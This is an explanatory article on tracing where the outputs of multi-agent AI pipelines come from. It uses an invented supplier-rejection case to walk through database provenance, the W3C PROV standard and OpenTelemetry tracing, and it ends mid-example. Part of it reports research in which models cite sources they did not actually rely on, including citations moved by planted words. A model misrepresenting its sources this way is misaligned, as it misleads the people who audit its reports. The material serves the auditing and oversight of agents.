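# Tracing Information Through Networks of AI Agents

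## What a lineage record contains

Lineage is the chain of sources and steps that produced an output of a computer system. Database designers, security investigators and scientists who run large computations have long recorded it so that anyone who doubts a result can look up what went into it. Lineage can also be recorded for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching, calling tools or messaging other agents, to complete a task. In an agent pipeline, several agents share one task, and one agent's output becomes another's input.

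Mistakes in such pipelines pass from one agent to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three "deep research" systems, in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles a report. An automated judge checked a sample of each agent's sentences against the input that agent had received. In Nvidia's system, AI-Q, the judge found fault with 3.8% of the snippets the searcher copied from single pages, but with 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher's notes. The faults ranged from statements the agent's input didn't support to missing citations. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a metal 3D-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer partly from its earlier choices, so one error can affect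 all the layers above.

### The case of supplier K

In an invented example, a manufacturer buys parts through three agents. Scout searches for information about suppliers, Analyst writes a risk note, and Buyer decides whether to buy from them. Buyer rejects a supplier when it has two reports of a disruption. This week it rejected supplier K over a factory fire.

Last quarter a news article, item *a*, wrongly reported a fire at K in a mix-up with another firm. Another company's agent wrote a newsletter, item *b*, from that article. Analyst also read the article that quarter and saved a memory note about it, item *c*. When K came up again, Scout's search returned the newsletter, Analyst loaded its old note, and the risk note listed both. Buyer counted them as two reports, although both came from *a*. K's audited delivery record, item *d*, shows no interruption and would have cleared K, but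 the search ranked it 14th and passed on only the top 10.

### From a trace to a graph

Lineage is built from the trace, the recorded events of one run: prompts, model outputs, tool calls, results and messages. Most systems store the trace as a list in time order. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a list doesn't show how the events depend on one another. A call may reuse a file from many steps earlier, neighbouring calls may be unrelated, and raw traces rarely record which output fed which input.

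A provenance graph makes those connections explicit. Provenance is information about where data came from and how it was produced, and lineage is the part of it that leads to one output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, builds the graph from two kinds of node. A data node has content that can be compared with other content, such as a web page, memory note, message or answer. A step node is an event with an actor and a time interval, such as a search, memory read or stretch of reasoning.

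One log record usually describes both a step and its data. The record of Scout's search holds the query, the call and the results, and converting it produces a step node for the call and separate data nodes for the query and each result. Edges record that the call *used* the query and *generated* the results. Wang and colleagues define the graph as G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of directed edges, τ gives each node its type, λ labels each edge with a relation, and α attaches attributes such as time, actor and content. Two nodes can have several edges between them. For example, a page can be both the origin of a sentence and a justification for it, and each relation gets its own edge.

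Where the software did not log the connections, someone has to reconstruct them. AgentTrails extracts identifying strings, such as file names and storage identifiers, from each tool result and draws an edge to any later call whose arguments contain one of them. It keeps looser matches, such as a shared value or column name, as candidates. A language model then proposes corrections, and the program accepts only those that refer to real nodes and follow chronological order. AgentTrails keeps exact, candidate and model-refined edges distinct in the result. Wu and colleagues have hand-labelled 10 traces with 234 true edges as a test set but have not yet published a full evaluation, so nobody knows how many connections the method misses. In K's case, exact matching would probably find little, since a prose risk note might not repeat any identifier from the newsletter it was based on.

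### Order, access, influence and support

Four relationships between an input and a step look similar in a trace. Order means the input came before the step. Access means the input was available to the step, whether or not it mattered. Influence means the output would have been different, or had a different probability, without the input. Support means the input's content justifies a claim, whether or not the agent used the input.

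A tool can finish before the model answers without the model ever receiving the result, so the order of events does not show what the model had access to. The harness is the code between tool and model that decides what enters the context window, the text the model is given when it produces an output. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Its harness cut long tool results at a fixed length, removing whatever came last. Over 720 runs it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results. Among the cut results, one list of containers reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another list from the same results reached it in 99.3%.

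Some tracing tools treat the order of actions as a connection between them. *AgentTrace* (2026) draws "sequential edges" between consecutive actions of the same agent and counts them as causal dependencies. An agent's recent results usually remain in its context, so the previous action is a reasonable first place to look for a cause, but the graph records that possibility as a dependency. Wang and colleagues instead record time as an attribute of nodes and never draw an edge for it.

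It is just as common for a step to receive information that doesn't influence its output. When a step takes in ten retrieved passages, its output may depend on only one. *ACCORD* (2026) uses "overlooked" for a more serious case, in which the agent has already observed the information it needs but writes something that contradicts it. The contradiction does not prove that the information had no effect, since removing it might have changed the output in some other way. Determining whether it had an effect requires comparing the output with and without it.

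An input can also influence a decision without giving any reason for it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave shopping models pairs of products matched on price, rating and specifications. One listing said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences give the same information, so neither is a reason to prefer its product, but the models favoured the positive wording. To measure the effect, the researchers raised the price of the favoured product until the models chose it only half the time. The price increase for this wording was among the largest in the study. Its size is specific to these models and prompts, and the reference model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, but the distinction between influencing a decision and justifying it does not depend on the size of the effect.

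Support can hold without any of the other three. Wang and colleagues define it as a relation between two contents, in which a source supports a claim if, taking the source's content as given, the warrant for the claim rises above a threshold fixed in advance. A third party can judge this by reading the two texts, even if no agent ever saw the source. For example, K's delivery record would support a decision to keep K even though the record never left the search tool. Because the source's content is taken as given, the newsletter supports the claim that K's factory burned, even though the newsletter is wrong.

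### How edges come to exist

Because these facts differ, they are established in different ways. Wang and colleagues label every edge with its origin. The software that runs the agent logs instrumented edges as the agent works. Inferred edges are judgments that a person or a model makes afterwards. The agent itself reports declared edges, as when it cites a source. Their scheme has nine relations, three of them taken unchanged from the W3C PROV standard for provenance, and the origins allowed vary by relation.

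| Relation | What it asserts | Possible origin | Example from supplier K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied this data to the step | Instrumented | Analyst's writing step used *b* and *c* |
| Generate | The step produced this data | Instrumented | The writing step generated the risk note |
| Trigger | This is why the step happened at all | Instrumented or inferred | The note's arrival triggered Buyer's decision step |
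| Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | Instrumented or inferred | A corrected memory note would overwrite *c* |
| Depend-on | The step would have behaved differently without this | Inferred | Buyer's decision depended on *c*, if one report would not have sufficed |
| Derive | One content is a transformation of another | Inferred or declared | *b* and *c* derive from *a* |
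| Support | One content justifies a claim or step | Inferred or declared | *b* supports the claim of a fire |
| Contradict | Two contents cannot both hold | Inferred or declared | *d* contradicts the claim that K's deliveries stopped |
| Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority ends reliance on an item | Inferred or declared | A published correction would invalidate *c* |

More logging cannot produce a Depend-on edge. A log can record that Analyst's note went to Buyer, but not whether Buyer would have decided differently without it, because that run never took place.

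Instrumented edges are reliable within their limits. A Use edge establishes only access, and a log that begins where the harness delivers a result omits whatever the harness discarded earlier. Sehgal and colleagues note that, in general, information lost on the way into a log cannot be detected from that log.

Inferred edges include any mistakes made in inferring them. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng et al., 2026) links each sentence of an agent's output to a likely source by comparing numerical representations of meaning. For each input document, the program finds the passage closest in meaning to the sentence, then picks the document with the best match. On answers from three models, with 63 to 70 sentences each, it identified the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, choosing among only three types: the user's prompt, the web, or the model's own knowledge. Comparing every output sentence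 with every input sentence was less accurate, at 41% to 57%, because a few of the thousands of web sentences will resemble almost any output sentence by chance.

Language model judges do not remove the difficulty. Hirsch and colleagues found that their judge's verdicts exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the judge and the annotators and 0.71 between the annotators, so part of the disagreement comes from the task. Results also depend on which model is used. In *DCFA* (2026), different models drew dependency graphs from the same agent traces, and one averaged 68.9 edges per graph while another averaged 46.4.

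Wang and colleagues rank declared edges as the weakest. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the statement actually depended on the document. A model can produce an answer from its training, then find and cite a passage that agrees with it. That citation is correct but misrepresents where the answer came from.

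Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily planted words can change a model's citations. A model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran it again. In one case, the model had correctly named the actor who played the Joker and cited his biography. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a cartoon. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on another, and 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. All the models tested had seven billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the largest systems. A citation that did not move also does not prove that the model used the cited passage.

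The edges in a graph that mixes all three origins are therefore not equally reliable, and Wang and colleagues warn against scoring such a graph with a single accuracy figure. Errors also compound along a path. If three inferred edges in a row each have a three-in-four chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the whole path is right about 42% of the time. Keeping the origins separate also makes some errors visible. For example, when an agent declares a Support edge that an independent judge does not also find, the mismatch reveals a faulty citation that a single shared label would hide.

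### The graph behind the rejection

K's graph, read backwards, starts at the rejection, which Buyer's decision step generated using the purchasing rule and the risk note. Analyst's writing step generated the note using *b* and *c*. Scout's search generated the list of results that contained *b*, and *c* came from memory. All of these edges can be instrumented, and together they show two separate branches of evidence.

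The branches meet only outside this run. Analyst wrote *c* from *a* last quarter, so the record includes that edge if the note names its source or someone later matches the two texts. The edge from *a* to *b* arose inside another company, and the manufacturer does not have that company's logs. Item *d* has no edge to Analyst or Buyer, and it has no node if Scout's log kept only the ten results that the search passed on.

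Souza and colleagues say users should be able to use such a graph to find which data led an agent to a decision, how the decision affected the rest of the workflow, which later outputs it touched, and where wrong data entered and through which agents it spread. The following questions apply their list to K and add two that it leaves out.

- What did Analyst and Buyer have before them when they acted? The instrumented edges answer this.
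- Where did the claim of a fire begin, and do *b* and *c* go back to the same place? The answer rests on Derive edges, one of them hidden in another company.
- Would Buyer have kept K with either report removed? Someone has to run the decision again to find out.
- Does any source justify the claim, and does any contradict it? A reader must compare the texts, including texts that no agent received.
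- Why did *d* never reach Analyst? The investigator needs the search tool's full ranking and the cut-off that the software applied.
- What else did agents make from *a*? The graph has to run forwards as well, from the article to every other note and purchase that drew on it.

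## Choosing which question about origin to answer

Someone who asks where K's rejection came from may want a list of sources, the place where a wrong name entered, or a forecast of what would change if the publisher withdrew the article. Between 2000 and 2007, database researchers separately defined such questions for query results. A query combines a few operators with fixed meanings, so a program can calculate exactly which source rows contributed to each row of the result.

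To apply the definitions to K, suppose that Buyer's rule runs as a query, rather than a language model reading it. A table of reports has one row each for the article *a*, the newsletter *b* and the memory note *c*, and another holds the delivery record *d*. The query joins the report table to itself, pairing up rows, and keeps each pair of different reports about the same supplier once. It then projects the pairs onto the supplier's name, dropping the other columns and merging duplicates. K appears in the result if the table holds at least one such pair. Buyer originally had only *b* and *c*, but the definitions are easier to tell apart with all three.

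### Lineage and why-provenance

*Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment* (Cui, Widom and Wiener, 2000) is about data warehouses, which store the results of queries over other databases. It defines the lineage of a stored item as the set of source items that produced it. In this narrow sense, K's lineage is {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The set doesn't include the steps that led to K or show that any two reports would have been enough.

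Why-provenance adds that information. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced it, and *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) later compared it with the other kinds. A witness is a set of source records sufficient to guarantee that a given row appears in the result. K's row has eight witnesses among the four items, since any set with at least two reports is a witness, with or without *d*. The number of witnesses can grow exponentially in a large database, so why-provenance lists only a smaller collection that a program can calculate from the query. For K that collection is {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}. All three are minimal, because removing any record from one leaves a set that is not a witness.

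The records in a witness are together sufficient for the output, but any one of them may be unnecessary. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), which applies the database terms to AI agents, nonetheless describes why-provenance as the records "necessary" to justify an output. With three reports on file, none is necessary, because the other two would still get K rejected. An investigator who read {*a*, *b*} as a list of necessary records would wrongly expect K to be cleared if either one disappeared.

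### Where-provenance

Where-provenance identifies the cells in the source tables from which the query copied a single value. If the query takes the name in K's row from the first report in each pair, the name comes from the rows for *a* and *b*; if it uses the second report, the name comes from the rows for *b* and *c*. The two versions of the query always return the same answer, but their where-provenance differs. Cheney and colleagues show the same effect with a travel agency's name, which appears in both a table of agencies and a table of tours.

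Every cell in a result's where-provenance lies in a row that belongs to some witness, but a row can belong to a witness without supplying any value. When the query takes the first report's name, for example, *c* belongs to two witnesses but contributes nothing to the text of the result. Where-provenance is therefore a poor guide to why Buyer acted, but it helps find the original mistake, because following the copied name back through the records leads to the sentence that first confused K with another firm.

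### How-provenance

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, assign a variable to each source row and calculate with the variables as the query runs. A join multiplies the variables of the rows it combines, while a union or projection adds the variables of rows that lead to the same result. A filter multiplies by 1 if a row passes and by 0 if it does not. A product therefore means that the query used the rows together, and a sum means that it had alternatives. K's row gets the polynomial

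*ab* + *ac* + *bc*.

These polynomials form a semiring, a system whose addition and multiplication follow the usual rules of school algebra, but without subtraction. Green and colleagues proved that the standard laws of queries, such as a join giving the same result in either order, hold for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring.

Now suppose that an investigator has established that *b* and *c* both derive from *a*. Replacing each of them with *a* gives

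*a*·*a* + *a*·*a* + *a*·*a* = 3*a*².

The coefficient 3 is the number of ways the query can derive the rejection, one for each pair of reports. It does not measure how well confirmed the fire is. The exponent 2 shows that every derivation uses *a* twice, so the same report filled both places in a rule that requires two. Dropping the coefficient and the exponent leaves the single witness {*a*}, so the article alone was enough, given that the newsletter and the note came from it.

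The witness alone would not show that *a* was used twice. A rule that required only one report would have the same witness, {*a*}, but its polynomial would be 3*a*. Cheney and colleagues point out that one can derive why-provenance from how-provenance, but not always the reverse. Buyer's operator could use the polynomial to accept a rejection only if some term contains two different original sources, which no term of 3*a*² does. Green and colleagues list a similar use, trust conditions based on provenance, among the aims in their talk on the work, along with tracking the effects of deletions.

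Someone has to establish the Derive edges before applying the algebra, so the algebra cannot be used to discover that the reports share an origin. If the edge from *a* to *b* is wrong, so is 3*a*².

The coefficient also depends on how the programmer wrote the query. A version that kept every pair in both orders would produce 2*ab* + 2*ac* + 2*bc*, and then 6*a*². Minimal witnesses are the same for every equivalent version of a query, which makes them safer to compare between systems.

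Agents that reuse one another's output can make the coefficients meaningless. Suppose a rule accepts a claim if a source states it, or if two accepted claims confirm it. With *v* for the claim and *s* for the source, the provenance satisfies *v* = *s* + *v*². Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself produces *s* + *s*² + 2*s*³ + 5*s*⁴ + 14*s*⁵ + …, an infinite series that Green and colleagues obtain from a recursive query. A single source can therefore confirm itself without limit, although {*s*} remains the only minimal witness. Giving each version of a note its own node in the graph avoids the loop, because a later note cannot feed an earlier one.

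### Withdrawing a source

Setting a variable to zero has the same effect as removing its row from the table. If an investigator treats the three reports as separate and sets *a* to zero, *ab* + *ac* + *bc* becomes *bc*, so the rejection still stands after the article is withdrawn. If the investigator first replaces *b* and *c* with *a*, the expression is 3*a*², which becomes 0, and the rejection no longer stands. The two predictions differ only because of the Derive edges.

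Such a prediction doesn't require running the query again, because, as Green and colleagues proved, putting values into the polynomial afterwards gives the same result as putting them on the source rows and then running the query. *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors (Extended Version)* (2026) relies on the same property to mark source rows as correct or incorrect after a query has finished.

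A lineage set is not enough for this. In an example from Green and colleagues, two rows of a result have the same lineage set {*r*, *s*} but different polynomials, 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *r* is unreliable, setting it to zero eliminates the first row and leaves the second with 2*s*². An investigator with only the sets would have to treat both rows as equally suspect.

An investigator who replaces *b* with *a* can no longer ask about the newsletter separately. The investigator can instead write *b* as *an* and *c* as *am*, where *n* stands for the newsletter and *m* for the memory note. The full polynomial then becomes *a*²*n* + *a*²*m* + *a*²*nm*, and only withdrawing *a* eliminates every term. In the original case, with just *b* and *c* on file, the polynomial is *a*²*nm*, so withdrawing any one of the article, the newsletter or the note would have cleared K.

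These predictions apply to positive queries, which only select, combine and merge rows. If Buyer's rule also included the exception "unless an audited record shows uninterrupted deliveries", K's rejection would depend partly on the absence of *d*, which a polynomial without subtraction cannot express.

### What a model call changes

In the original case, one language model wrote the risk note and another read and applied the purchasing rule. The polynomial therefore describes the rule Buyer was supposed to follow, not the actual computation, because no one can break a model call into joins and unions. The model may ignore one passage, merge two others, let a third override them, or answer from its training. Changing the order of the passages may also change the answer, which violates the laws the algebra depends on.

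Researchers in information-flow control, a security technique that labels data and restricts where labelled data may go, face the same obstacle. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), one can currently only assume that a model's output carries all the labels on its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies that rule in an agent's planning loop, so the model's response inherits the labels of the whole prompt.

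Taking the union at every step means using, in Green and colleagues' terms, a semiring whose addition and multiplication are both set union. The result is the lineage set, the coarsest of the four kinds. For Analyst's note, it would include *b*, *c*, Analyst's instructions and anything else in the context window. It can still rule out an input such as *d*, which Analyst's model did not read in that run because it never entered the context.

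The union rule makes a system less useful over a long run because labels accumulate and never disappear. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured this "label creep" in a simulator while varying the number of agents, their connections and their tools. The loss of usefulness correlated strongly with features of the system's structure (rank correlation as high as 0.96). A better layout reduced the loss but could not eliminate it, so the paper argues for mechanisms that remove labels when there is good reason to.

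The thesis *Supporting fine-grained database lineage tracking* proposes tracing information through opaque functions in ordinary software by instrumenting their binary code, though it calls tracing through such functions "inherently difficult". This would achieve little with a language model, which computes each word of its output from nearly all of its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input, and research into the model's internal workings, but neither yet provides an exact answer.

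### Finding witnesses by running the model again

The definition of a witness requires only a way to check whether part of the input is enough, not any knowledge of operators. One can check this by running the model on that part. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a program built on this idea. BLIP looks for a set of sentences, kept in their original order, from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question. The set is minimal if deleting any one sentence changes the answer. When two answers differ in wording, another model judges whether they mean the same thing. Such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 labelled pairs of texts.

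Testing every subset of *n* sentences would take 2ⁿ calls. BLIP instead divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and adds blocks until they reproduce the answer. If that takes too long, it switches to a binary search over the ranking. It then deletes sentences in batches of one, two, four and so on, as long as the remaining text still produces the answer. On three collections of questions about documents, its best versions reduced the text to between 3% and 8% of its length and cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as asking the original question. When Lin and colleagues asked three models which sentences their answers came from, the chosen sentences reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases.

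Adding text to a language model's input sometimes removes the result, whereas adding rows to a database witness never does. Lin and colleagues tested 100 random larger sets containing each minimal set. Depending on the model and the collection, 81% to 98% of the larger sets gave the same answer. These figures are averages over the larger sets. The paper presents them as the share of tasks for which every larger set gives the same answer, but that share can only be equal or lower.

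Randomness had less effect. Lin and colleagues ran 500 questions from each collection 50 times, with the models set to choose the most probable word at each step. The most common answer, counting equivalent wordings as one, accounted for 97% to 99.8% of the runs. Agents that sample their words at random would vary more, and a long risk note can vary in more ways than an answer to a single question.

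A set that reproduces an answer does not necessarily justify it. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a model shown only one entry from a paper's reference list gives the paper's correct publication year, because the cited paper happened to appear in the same year. Likewise, the number 3 alone is a witness for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Lin and colleagues conclude that only a person can tell useful witnesses from coincidental ones.

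BLIP can search for several minimal sets but is not guaranteed to find them all, and predicting the effect of a withdrawal requires all of them. If it returned {*b*} as the witness for the fire in Analyst's note, an investigator might conclude that the claim would disappear without the newsletter. But the memory note *c* contains the same claim, so the model would probably have repeated it anyway.

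### Steps that still have exact provenance

Much of an agent pipeline is ordinary software, and the database methods still work there. If Scout calls a tool that queries a database, *ProvSQL* (2025) can rewrite the query so that the PostgreSQL database system calculates the annotations along with the results. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) applies rewriting across database systems. For sums and similar totals, it attaches each contributing amount to the rows that produced it. For example, (*t*₁·*t*₅) ⊗ 100 means that the amount 100 came from joining rows *t*₁ and *t*₅.

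A filter with a fixed condition is also exact, since each item passes or fails on its own. So are a memory lookup by name, which copies a stored note, and a purchasing rule written in code. Scout's top-10 cut-off is harder because an item's place depends on the other items. If the newsletter disappeared, the result ranked 11th would move onto the list, so removing an input can create an output. A positive polynomial cannot represent that, but it can be fully explained from a log of the full ranking and the cut-off.

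Each field of a structured tool result can have its own label, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, so code that reads only a price inherits only the price's label. This advantage is lost once a model reads the whole result. Tools whose workings the operator cannot see need the same caution as a model call, although partial knowledge helps. *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations* (Cui and Widom, 2003) presents methods for tracing data through arbitrary processing steps. These methods use whatever is known about a step's structure and still work when nothing is known.

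Provenance can be calculated exactly for some steps even when others are uncertain. *Determination Provenance* (2026) deals with databases whose specifications permit several outcomes. Once an outcome has occurred, ordinary semiring provenance calculated for that outcome is enough to explain the execution. An agent run can be handled the same way, by treating each recorded model output as a new source with its own variable and calculating exactly from there. This would explain how the recorded note led to K's rejection, but not how often the model would have written the same note. Answering that requires comparing possible outcomes.

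Little research on agents uses database provenance theory so far. Wang and colleagues assembled their survey by following citations from 15 starting works, none of which comes from that theory. One exception is *PAGR* (2026), a design for systems that retrieve facts for a language model. It attaches provenance polynomials to certified facts, so that a product again means joint use and a sum means alternative derivations. *PAGR* also describes related work by Gann and Gertz that turns retrieved passages into short programs in the logic language Prolog, whose execution links each reasoning step to a source. Both approaches move some of the reasoning out of the model and into operators with known meanings, but someone still has to check the conversion of prose into facts or programs.

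Lin and colleagues similarly recommend that, for questions with logical conditions, a model write a database query instead of processing the data itself. For K, a model could extract each report into a table row, and code could do the counting. The polynomial would then describe what Buyer actually did.

The choice also depends on when provenance is computed. Cheney and colleagues distinguish eager methods, which store annotations while a query runs, from lazy ones, which work out the provenance later from the source data, the output and the query. Lazy methods add no work during the run but fail if the source data has disappeared. Searching for witnesses with BLIP is lazy, so it needs the exact context and the same model to still be available. In many pipelines, polynomials for coded steps add little enough overhead to record as the agents work.

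### Matching the question to the provenance

| Question | Kind of provenance | Answer for supplier K |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources could have contributed? | Lineage set | *a*, *b* and *c*, plus everything else in the context of each model call |
| Which sources would have been enough? | Why-provenance | Any two reports, or *a* alone once the derivations are known |
| Where did this name come from? | Where-provenance | The article that confused K with another firm |
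| Did the rule count one source twice? | How-provenance, written in terms of original sources | Yes, because every term contains *a*² |
| Would the decision survive a withdrawal? | How-provenance, or a complete list of minimal witnesses | Not if the publisher withdraws *a* |
| Which part of its context was enough for a model's answer? | A witness found by running the model again | Perhaps *b* or *c* alone, for the claim of a fire |
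| Why did *d* not appear? | None of these; it needs a separate "why-not" provenance | The search tool's ranking and cut-off |

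## Recording an agent run with W3C PROV and OpenTelemetry

An investigator can work out provenance only from what software recorded while the agents ran. Two standards cover different parts of this task. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a vocabulary for describing how things were produced, but it includes no software for capturing a run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies such software and common names for what it records, but its traces describe operations and leave out most of the data that passed between them.

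### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a digital, physical or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a web page, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the newspaper that published article *a* and Buyer are both PROV agents.

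Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a thing that changes is recorded as several entities. W3C treats the BBC News home page of 3 April 2012 as a different entity from the next day's page. If the newspaper corrects *a*, the corrected version needs its own identifier. Otherwise the record would connect Analyst's note about a fire to an article that no longer mentions the fire.

PROV names its relations in the past tense, and each one points from the later item back to the earlier.

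| Relation | Meaning | Example from supplier K |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | Analyst's writing step used *b* |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | The writing step produced the risk note |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced | Buyer's decision step used something from Analyst's writing step |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity is a transformation or update of another, or someone built it from the other | *c* came from *a* |
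| wasAttributedTo | A PROV agent bears some responsibility for an entity | Analyst is responsible for the risk note |

A companion document from W3C gives rules for adding statements automatically. If the writing step generated the note and the decision step used it, a program may add that the writing step informed the decision step. If the record states only that one step informed the other (wasInformedBy), a program may infer that some entity passed between them, but not which one.

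The relation also isn't transitive. Suppose a record treats each agent's whole run as one activity. Analyst sends Buyer a draft on Monday, Buyer decides that day, and Scout's results reach Analyst on Tuesday. The record shows that Scout informed Analyst and Analyst informed Buyer, but nothing from Scout could have reached Buyer. Recording each model call as its own activity avoids this problem.

An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. In a W3C example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Likewise, the risk note need not derive from every search result in Analyst's context. W3C does not specify how to establish a derivation.

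PROV uses "influence" in a much weaker sense than changing an output. Under W3C's rules, every entity that an activity uses counts as influencing it. A query for everything that influenced Analyst's writing step would therefore return everything the step had access to.

### PROV-AGENT and the metal printer

PROV predates language-model agents and has no terms for prompts or model calls. PROV-AGENT, a provenance model by Souza and colleagues, adds them as special cases of PROV's types. An AIAgent is a kind of PROV agent. AgentTool and AIModelInvocation are kinds of activity, the first being one execution of a tool and the second one call to a model. Prompts, responses, the data that tools read and write, and the records of which hardware ran each task are entities. Each invocation uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its provider and settings, and generates a response attributed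 to the agent.

Souza and colleagues built the capture into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. It works with tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The developer adds a decorator, a line of code above the tool's definition, which saves the tool's arguments and return value each time it runs and links the execution to the agent. The developer also passes the model object to a wrapper, which saves each prompt and response and the model's details. When a tool relies on a model's answer, Flowcept adds a wasInformedBy statement from the tool execution to the model call.

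The capture covers only code that a developer has prepared this way. A tool that called a model without the wrapper would appear in the graph as ordinary software. The first implementation saves only an agent's identifier and name, although the PROV-AGENT model allows for version information, so changing an agent's code during a run would not change its entry in the graph.

At Oak Ridge, sensors on the metal printer collect data as it makes each layer. A physics model on the laboratory's high-performance computers predicts how different settings would affect the coming layers, and another task scores the options. The agent's tool puts the scores into a prompt with other information, such as earlier decisions and user guidance, and asks GPT-4o to choose. The agent chooses once per layer, and a print can have thousands of layers.

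Souza and colleagues describe five queries on the resulting graph. One starts from a decision and works back through the scores and the physics model to the sensor data and the experiment's settings. Another retrieves the prompt and response behind a choice that someone has already noticed is surprising. A third looks for one decision's influence on later ones by following `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` statements forward to the last layer. Every decision uses the one before it, so for an error in layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print, this query would return all 998 later decisions, whether or not the error changed them.

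Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one. The examples show that the graph can hold the information an investigator needs. Souza and colleagues did not measure how often the answers were correct, how many connections the system failed to record or how much it slowed the agents.

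### Spans and the conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry records a run as a trace, which is a set of spans. Each span records one timed operation, with its name, start and end times, a list of attributes and a pointer to its parent, the span of the operation that started it. The spans in a trace share an identifier, so a program can collect them and follow the parent pointers to build a tree. Engineers use these trees to find slow or failing steps in web services.

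Traces from different tools are hard to combine if every developer names the attributes differently. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes naming conventions, and in April 2024 it formed a group to write them for generative AI, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has operation names for a model call (`chat`), a search (`retrieval`) and a tool call (`execute_tool`). Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has names for creating an agent (`create_agent`) and running one (`invoke_agent`). Version 1.41 of the conventions added `invoke_workflow` for a predefined sequence of steps.

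The conventions also set a requirement level for each attribute. "Opt-in" attributes stay out of the trace unless an operator asks for them.

| Information | Attribute | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required |
| Agent's name and version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Required when available |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required when available |
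| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Tool and identifier of the call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended |
| Documents found, with scores | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Opt-in |
| Tool's arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| Text sent to and from the model | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |

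With the defaults, a trace of K's rejection would show that Analyst loaded a memory and called a model, which model it was, and how long each step took. It would not contain the newsletter, the memory note, the risk note or the reason for the rejection.

OpenTelemetry does not record prompts and outputs by default because they are often sensitive and large. An operator can choose to save them on the spans, where anyone with access to the traces can read them. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. The format for these references was still undecided when the conventions moved to a new location, and the passage about it contained a "TODO".

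OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* confirms that the conventions now have their own repository but doesn't say when they moved. OpenTelemetry (2026) created the repository on 5 May. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. According to Boyu Wang, the conventions still had the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

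Names can therefore still change, and some already have. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and combined the separate event for each chat message into three attributes. OpenTelemetry asks older instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) to keep its old names unless an operator switches to the new ones. If Scout's software uses the old names and Analyst's uses the new ones, a search on `gen_ai.provider.name` finds only Analyst's model calls. Saving the version number with each span lets an investigator translate between the old and new names.

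### One run written two ways

Suppose a small program runs Scout, Analyst and Buyer in turn. The spans below have short identifiers, and the explanatory notes on the right would not appear in a default trace.

```
s1  invoke_workflow supplier_review
├── s2  invoke_agent Scout
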